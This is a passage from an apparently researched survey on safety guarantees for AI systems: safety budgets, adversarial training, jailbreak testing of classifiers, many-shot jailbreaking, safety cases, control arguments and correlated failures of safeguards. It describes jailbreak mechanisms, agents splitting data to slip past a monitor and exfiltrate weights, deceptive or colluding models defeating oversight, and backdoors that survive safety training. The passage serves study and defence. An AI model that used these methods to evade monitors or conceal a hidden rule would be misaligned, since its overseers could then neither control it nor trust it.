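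An almost-sure guarantee also depends on knowing what can happen. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that makes an action safe by looking at the worst outcome with a positive probability. They don't need to know how likely each outcome is, only whether it is possible. If every possible outcome has probability at least $\mu$, the number of samples they need for each combination of state and action is

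$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the chance of missing something. With 100 states, 10 actions and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 15,000 samples when $\mu$ is one in a thousand, and about 15 million when it is one in a million. Someone therefore has to know in advance how rare the rarest possible event is. If an even rarer event causes damage, the sample may not contain it and the calculated budget may be too small.

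*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the budget method to chatbots. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and controls how the model writes each answer. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the system subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. The system repeatedly samples several continuations and keeps the most promising. A small network, trained on the chatbot's internal state, predicts whether each continuation will lead to a good answer within the budget.

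Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal solution is almost surely safe. In their experiments, 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget when their system, InferenceGuard, used Alpaca-7B, a chatbot without safety training, and 100% did when it used Beaver-7B-v3, which had such training. An almost surely safe system would have scored 100% with both. InferenceGuard fell short because it searches a limited number of continuations using an imperfect prediction, and sometimes finds none within the budget.

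Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's total stays within the budget. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low score, that answer counts as safe under the theorem. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to measure safety rates in their experiments, so those rates wouldn't reveal such errors. They leave adversarial prompts to future work, although adversaries are one of the main reasons to want a guarantee this strong.

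### Training against an attacker

When developers can't prove that a model always satisfies a constraint, they can search for inputs that make it fail and train on them. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, tried this with a system that writes short continuations of stories. A classifier had to block any continuation in which someone gets hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues described the project in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022).

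Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations of ordinary story excerpts described an injury. The first version of the classifier, with a cautious threshold, reduced this to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. Someone reading one random continuation every ten seconds would need about 90 hours to find a failure. But paid contractors trying to fool the classifier succeeded in 20 minutes on average, or in 13 minutes with a tool that suggested which words to change.

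The researchers then trained the classifier on successful attacks. This raised the average time needed to defeat it to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it, but didn't noticeably change the failure rate on ordinary excerpts. That rate was already close to the smallest the researchers could measure, so it was a poor measure of how much the training had helped. Doubling the attacker's effort is useful, but a filter that someone can defeat in under an hour is far from a worst-case guarantee.

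Later defences take much more effort to break. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, trained to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to most of the test questions, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. In a public test of a more practical version, four people got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a single method that worked at every level. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an improved system from January 2026. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and its developers report strong protection after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

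These hours apply only to the people who attacked and the methods they knew. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, shows that a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had stopped almost every attack, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

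### Whether every possible behaviour can be prompted

There is also a theoretical argument that attackers will always succeed against a language model on its own. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the model's output distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

$$P = \alpha\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{good}}.$$

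Safety training may make $\alpha$ very small without making it zero. An attacker then writes a prompt $s$ in the style of the bad part. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues in that style become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}.$$

Suppose each sentence of the prompt is on average $e^{\beta}$ times as likely under the bad part as under the good part. The odds of the bad part then grow by that factor with each sentence. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha$ at one in a million, an attacker needs 19 sentences for a 99% chance of bad behaviour. If further training makes $\alpha$ a million times smaller, the attacker needs 33. In this model, making a behaviour rarer hardly protects against an attacker who can write a longer prompt.

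The result depends on several assumptions. The two parts have to remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and the bad part has to keep behaving badly after the prompt. The prompt has to fit within the model's length limit, and no separate filter can block the prompt or the answer. The most doubtful assumption is that the model treats the attacker's text as evidence about how it should continue. A model that only predicts text may do this, but a chatbot can learn to treat the user's words as someone else's, in which case a page of menacing text from a user doesn't necessarily make a menacing reply more likely.

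Experiments give the argument some support. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The more dialogues they included, up to several hundred, the more often the real model complied. So the mechanism exists in practice, although it needed many more examples than in the calculation above. If Wolf and colleagues are right, a developer has to remove the behaviour completely or put a safeguard outside the model.

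### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general design for such safeguards with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what remains uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. When certainty isn't possible, the proof may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

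For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would contain equations for current flow and a range of possible demand. The specification would limit voltages and the load on each line. If the system proposed a plan without a valid proof, a simpler controller would take over.

Some worst-case guarantees already exist on a small scale. The 2026 verification competition included neural networks that predict settings for a power grid. Entrants had to check whether the predictions roughly respect limits on voltage, generation and line capacity when demand varies around a given pattern. The winner proved 62 of 69 properties and refuted six.

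The main objection is that most of the world, and most kinds of harm, are much harder to specify than a voltage limit. Even in the power-grid task, the designers acknowledge that the variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model precisely. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on human bodies. A specification that rules out manipulating a user would need a mathematical definition of manipulation.

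The world model also limits how strong the final guarantee can be. The overall probability of harm is at most the proven probability plus the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, they can claim only that the total risk is at most about 1%. Knight Capital's failure involved a mistake in installing the software, which a proof about the trading algorithm alone wouldn't have covered.

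Supporters can reply that a world model can be useful without being precise. It can be deliberately pessimistic and allow for more outcomes than could really occur. A bridge engineer, for example, assumes a load heavier than any the bridge should carry instead of predicting the weight of every lorry. A specification can also be useful without defining harm in general. Each of ACAS Xu's ten properties rules out a recognizable mistake, though together they don't define a safe flight.

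AI may also greatly reduce the effort this work takes. Anthropic's Claude built most of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, over two months under the direction of two researchers. The tool settled 3,108 checks in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. AI systems could also draft world models and search for proofs, and a small, trusted program could check each proof.

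A verification program can't check whether the specification matches what people meant, so a person still has to judge that. This is manageable for ten properties of an aircraft system, but a general-purpose assistant would need a specification that covers every kind of harm an open-ended conversation can cause.

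## The case that testing must be joined to an argument about the whole system

Developers can test a system even when nobody can write a full specification for it, but a simple calculation shows that a test can establish little about very rare failures. People who take the fourth position start from that calculation and think a test result supports a safety claim only when it comes with an argument about how the system works, what surrounds it and what happens when it fails.

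### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the operator needs a test that a model with a failure rate of $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

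Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate below $p$ rises from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$. These figures assume that the trials resemble the cases the model will meet in use.

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive. If a critical system only just meets the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement excluded software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini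 think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

By the $3/p$ rule, testing one copy of the software to this standard would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) has a similar calculation for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. Software that just met the target would run for 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Running that many hours would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

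A chatbot is easier to test in this respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each output is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the output. Chatbot developers usually have another model judge the outputs, and extra trials don't correct that model's mistakes.

### Why repairs and backup versions don't solve the problem

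Engineers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement after each repair, using data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would meet the aviation target, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

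Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

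A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. New faults are harder to rule out when a neural network is retrained, since retraining changes many parameters at once and can alter behaviour unrelated to the original fault.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, independently of one another, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But different teams can make the same mistake, particularly on the hardest parts of the problem. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at this level of reliability. To confirm that the three versions fail together only once in a billion hours, an engineer would have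 to run them for billions of hours, which is the test the extra versions were supposed to make unnecessary.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered theoretical models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Engineers who combine these with testing can justify stronger claims, but not a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

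Measuring reliability is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, and warns that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Modest reliability is also often sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

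The design of the larger system can also make a modest level of reliability sufficient. Suppose a nuclear reactor needs its emergency shutdown system about once a year, and the shutdown software fails once in 10,000 demands. About once in 10,000 years, the reactor will need a shutdown and not get one. Engineers can test for that failure rate with about 30,000 simulated emergencies. The conclusion depends on both the test and an argument that the simulations are realistic and that emergencies are that infrequent.

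### Combining a test with what people already believe

The $3/p$ rule does not use anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most some very low value $\epsilon$, and the method assumes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it.

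Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the system must not exceed. In the least favourable case, a good system has a rate of exactly $\epsilon$, which makes it as likely as possible to fail the test. A bad one has a rate just above $p$, which makes it as likely as possible to pass. After $n$ trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

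$$\text{confidence that the rate is at most } p \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For the aviation target, an assessor who is 90% confident that the software has no relevant faults, so that $\epsilon = 0$, would need about 750 million hours of testing without a failure to become 95% confident. That is a quarter of what the $3/p$ rule requires, but still about 85,000 years. A more realistic test of 100,000 hours would raise the assessor's confidence to only 90.0009%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no testing. For targets this strict, practically all the confidence comes from the argument behind the prior belief, so that argument needs at least as much scrutiny as the test.

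### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a less extreme target because they can be compared with human drivers. US drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This is the $3/p$ rule again, with $p$ equal to 1.09 in 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

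Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared crash rates over its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

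The same distance is too short to compare deaths separately. At the national human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 54% chance of no deaths. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles, and for that distance the chance would be 25%. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi service, because it includes fast rural roads. Waymo also updated its software along the way, so the miles weren't all driven by the same version.

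Prior evidence makes more difference here than in aviation. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before counting any deaths, that the cars have at most a tenth of the human death rate. Under the conservative formula, 76 million miles without a death would then justify 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Without the prior belief, it would take 275 million miles.

The injury figures could support that belief only if the mistakes that kill people are mostly the same ones that injure them. This is plausible for collisions at junctions, where speed and luck often determine how badly someone is hurt, but less so for faults that appear only in rare circumstances and are usually fatal. The mileage can't show which of these matters more, so the assessor needs evidence about how the cars perceive the road and what they do when a sensor fails.

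### Safety cases

Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out. A useful claim must therefore state explicitly what it covers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

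*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into six steps. Suppose a company wants to run a thousand copies of an AI agent on its own servers for six months to write software.

1. The company defines the whole system and the decision it has to make. The system includes the thousand agents, the programs that monitor them and the people who review what the monitors flag.
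2. It lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable, such as an agent copying its own parameters to an outside server.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't get into the servers.
4. It divides the system into smaller parts, such as one agent and its monitor.
5. It argues that each part, by itself, is sufficiently unlikely to cause any of the unacceptable outcomes.
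6. It does the same for combinations of parts. A monitor might stop one agent from sending out a large file, for instance, but overlook a thousand agents that each send a small piece.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment should be below a stated threshold, such as 0.1%. If the agents carry out a million tasks, that allows an average of about one catastrophe in a billion tasks. To show this by testing alone, the company would need about 3 billion tasks without a failure, so it has to support the claim with something besides testing.

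Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a whole AI system is safe, including inability and control arguments. An inability argument is that the system's agents couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Testers look for ways the agents might cause one, design easier tasks that any such plan would require, and train the agents to do those tasks as well as they can. If the agents still fail, they probably can't carry out the plans either. A control argument is that restrictions and monitoring would stop the agents even if they are dangerous. It is based on the assumption that some agents or users will try the best strategy available to them, so it doesn't depend on how often they would try.

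In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the agents could cause a catastrophe but won't, because they reliably behave as intended. A low average failure rate is most relevant to this argument, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a test can miss rare inputs and that users may together put more effort into attacks than the testers did. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems, which the developer must first show to be at least as credible as human experts.

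The four kinds contain sixteen more specific arguments, which Clymer and colleagues rated for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. The researchers expect developers to start with inability arguments and move to the others as models become more capable.

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*,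 noted that the guidelines covered only this kind of training, not a model's use inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduces safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to use by staff to public release. The company relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other computers, blocking dangerous outputs and monitoring what it does. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A central service can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and if the service fails, the models produce no output.

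The September guidelines also call for written dissents, a list of remaining risks and approval by senior staff. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that following them in full would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an agent's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would give a safety case more evidence, because attempts are more common than successes, so a developer can estimate their rate from fewer trials.

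### Whether safeguards fail together

Safety cases often rely on several layers of protection. If each of two layers misses 1% of attacks, and they fail independently, together they miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and the pair still misses 1%. In general, if each layer misses a share $m$ of attacks and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

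$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m$ at 1%, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

This can happen even if the layers don't influence each other. Suppose 98% of attacks are easy to catch and both layers always stop them, while each layer misses half of the remaining 2%. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks. If the layers fail independently on the hard attacks, both miss a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all attacks. That is 50 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently across all attacks, and an attacker who learns which attacks are hard will get through one time in four.

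A developer can check for this by testing the layers together. About 30,000 attacks with no joint miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the joint rate is below 0.01%. This is practical for spam or ordinary misuse. If the developer needs to show a rate below one in a billion, they face the same problem as Butler and Finelli's engineer with three versions of a program.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether methods for making AI systems behave as intended are likely to fail together. Ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail with a probability of one in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail:

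- **Cost:** safety costs more than developers will pay.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight.
- **Spread:** training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Judging:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
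- **Generalization:** good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Their assessments were as follows:

| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| Feedback from another AI | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weaker supervisor trains stronger model | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
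| Two AIs debate before a human judge | unclear | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Adjusting a model's internal concepts | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| AI that explains but doesn't act | fails | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |
| Human splits tasks into parts for weaker AIs | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

The first three methods are the easiest to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who used all three would get much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would give. Debate and the adjustment of internal concepts complement each other better, since generalization is the only weakness they share. Every other method has that weakness too, except the AI that doesn't act.

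Dung and Mai reached these assessments by reasoning rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable. For the last method, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness, but their discussion says AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. A shared weakness also does not establish that two methods' failures are correlated, because both can be vulnerable to deception without being fooled by the same deceptive model.

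They do cite one experiment in which safeguards failed together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied a language model with a hidden rule to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and training against attacks could all fail to remove the rule, even in combination. Multiplying the three methods' failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk.

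### The objection that safety cases rest on judgement

Someone has to decide which dangers to consider, whether two safeguards are independent enough and whether an easier task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one. Experts can misjudge these questions, and a developer who wants to release a product has an incentive to answer them in its own favour. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, cited by Clymer and colleagues, found that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on how a system might fail.

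The objection is strongest when a safety case includes very small probabilities. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has no record of similar predictions to show that such estimates are reliable. Butler and Finelli found that subjective arguments weren't strong enough to establish the independence of separately written programs as a fact. A safety case that assumes independence has the same weakness.

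Supporters of safety cases can reply that a test result also depends on judgement. Someone chose the test inputs, decided what counts as a failure and assumed that future users would resemble past ones. A developer who publishes only a failure rate leaves these choices undefended. In a safety case, the developer has to write them down, so a critic can challenge a particular assumption.

This reply works only if critics have enough time, access and independence. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, with at least as much expert effort, and that the two sides argue before the people who make the decision. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the assumptions after release and withdraw approval if one turns out to be false. If the company in the earlier example had assumed that outsiders couldn't get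 into its servers, a single break-in would be enough to reopen the case, even if no agent had done any harm.

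## Do models held to an average still fail badly in some cases?

The four positions disagree partly about how often models held to an average limit fail disastrously in practice. Such a limit permits rare disasters in principle, but training might seldom produce models that have them. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots and small chatbots.

### Robots among hazards

Tetteh and Fleming used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, a simple robot has to reach targets while avoiding hazards. In PointButton1, it has to press the right buttons. Each violation at a time step adds one to the cost, and the average total cost must not exceed 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

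Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms that constrain expected cost. SAC-, TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian adjust a multiplier on cost. CPO and FOCOPS choose each policy update so that the estimated average cost stays within the limit. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes with new layouts and averaged the ten highest episode costs. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

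| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% | Share of all cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
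| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. But in eight of the nine rows the mean cost was also over the limit, so those policies can't be used to show what happens when a model meets a limit on average. In the three rows with the highest returns, even the other 90% of episodes had an average cost of 40 or more.

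The clearest example is CPO on PointGoal1, where the mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and the rest averaged less than 6. Two more examples come from PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 there, and its worst tenth averaged 76. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm, had a mean of 20, and its worst tenth averaged 204. Since costs can't be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean. Both PointPush1 policies came close to that maximum, so nearly all their cost came from about ten episodes in a hundred.

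*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) extends this bound to a neural network that only estimates the distribution of costs. Suppose the limit is 25 and the network's quantile estimates have a root-mean-square error of 2. If the estimated mean is within the limit, the true average of the worst 10% can be as high as $(25+2)/0.1 = 270$. That average is at most $25 + 2/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 31$ if the network's estimate of it is within the limit.

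In all three clean cases, though, the robot performed too poorly to be useful. CPO's return was about a ninth of what the best algorithms achieved on the same task, and both returns on PointPush1 were about zero. The navigation results therefore show that a policy can have an acceptable average and a severe tail, but they show this only for policies that mostly failed at their tasks.

### Stricter constraints in navigation

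Tetteh and Fleming also tried four ways of imposing a stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

The first method, feasibility gating, uses a network that predicts whether the robot will commit a violation later in the episode. The robot pursues reward when the network predicts that it can stay safe, and otherwise tries only to reduce the predicted violation. Another method, which borrows from Sauté RL, shows the robot how much of its limit of 25 is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once the robot exceeds that limit.

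The other two methods use the tail directly. In one, the multiplier on cost responds to the worst 10% of the ten latest episodes instead of their mean. That 10% is a single episode, so it gives training very little information. In the other, a network predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each situation and action, and training penalizes the policy based on the highest of them.

All four methods failed the same way on PointGoal1. As the penalties increased, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130 and often got worse. The two tail-based methods did no better on PointButton1, where return stayed near zero and the tail was between 200 and 420.

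It is odd for a policy to fail at both the task and the cost limit because, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, a policy can reduce its cost by ceasing to perform the task. On PointGoal1, a robot that stood still outside the hazards would presumably have no cost. So a useless policy that meets the tail limit very probably exists, but none of the runs found one. At least part of the failure is therefore due to the optimization, and the experiment can't show that the limit itself was unreasonable.

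Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so that penalizing cost also discourages the movement the task requires. They looked into this by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and training OQ-SAC once for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
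| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The tail generally grew with the number of hazards, but it exceeded the limit even with one. With two, the robot earned nothing and still exceeded the limit in six episodes. Those six must have averaged at least 177 to produce a tail of 116. The tail can therefore exceed the limit even when most episodes are safe, if the few unsafe ones are bad enough.

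The row for eight hazards suggests that a stricter limit needn't reduce return to zero. About a third of those episodes were within the limit, and they earned 27.7 on average. If the robot could recognize the dangerous layouts in advance and stay put in them, it would keep an average return of about 9 with hardly any tail. That would be a large drop from 26.8, though the robot might still be useful enough to justify it. Nobody has shown that the robot could learn to tell the layouts apart.

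### Why running robots were easier to control

The outcome was very different in the locomotion tasks, where four simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d) have to run with a limit of 25 steps per episode above a speed threshold.

OQ-SAC penalizes the predicted tail of the cost and, during training, favours actions that might have higher reward and lower cost than it currently estimates. It kept the worst tenth within 25 in every run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, it stayed within 25 in four of five runs and reached 28.3 in the other.

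Penalizing the tail doesn't seem to have been necessary to control it. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with a penalty on the mean, every run still met the tail limit on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks they tried. The mean penalty also gave a higher return on Hopper, 1,246 compared with 877, though both figures varied a lot between runs. SAC-Lagrangian, with an ordinary limit on the average, also controlled the tail on Ant and Walker2d. Its worst tenth averaged about 6 on Ant and 7 on Walker2d.

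Lowering the limit on the average helped too. With the usual limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on HalfCheetah was 308 and its tail was 597. Training with a limit of 10 produced a policy whose tail was within 25, and a limit of 5 did the same on Hopper. These limits guarantee only that the worst tenth averages at most 100 or 50, respectively, so the actual tails were well below those maximums. But the HalfCheetah policy's return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. PPO-Lagrangian met the tail limit on Hopper when trained with a limit of 5, but none of the limits tried worked for it on HalfCheetah. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

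A method designed for the tail could also do badly. WCSAC estimates the tail by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, the worst tenth of its costs averaged 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. WCSAC met the limit on Ant, but its return was −683.

The two kinds of task probably differ because a runner can slow down slightly and keep most of its reward, while a robot surrounded by hazards may have to give up much more reward to stay safe. The episodes are consistent with this. With OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode was within the limit and the median return was 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes also had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the total. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing.

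This explanation is still tentative. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so any other difference between the two types of task could be responsible. Most results also come from three training runs, and each estimate of the tail uses only ten episodes. The tests of stricter constraints in navigation used one run per setting.

Results for the same algorithm can also differ greatly between studies. For SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, with the same limit of 25, Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of about 7, while Tetteh and Fleming report 308. For WCSAC on Ant, Keswani and colleagues report a return of 2,846, while Tetteh and Fleming report −683. Implementation and training choices evidently affect whether a policy meets even the average limit, so a bad tail in one study is weak evidence against the constraint itself. Keswani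 and colleagues' main results include only mean costs, which don't show whether their policies had better tails.

### Safety compensation in chatbots

Chatbots trained with Safe RLHF are a cleaner test of the average as a target, because they do meet their limit on average. Peng and colleagues (2025) examined the individual answers of such models for what they call "safety compensation", in which very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. For example, a safe answer with a cost of −10 and an unsafe one with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −2.5.

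Compensation also affects which answers training corrects. In this example the average cost is below the limit of 0, so Safe RLHF reduces the penalty on cost and concentrates on helpfulness, although the second answer is still unsafe. While the penalty lasts, lowering the safe answer's cost from −10 to −15 improves the average as much as lowering the unsafe answer's cost from 5 to 0.

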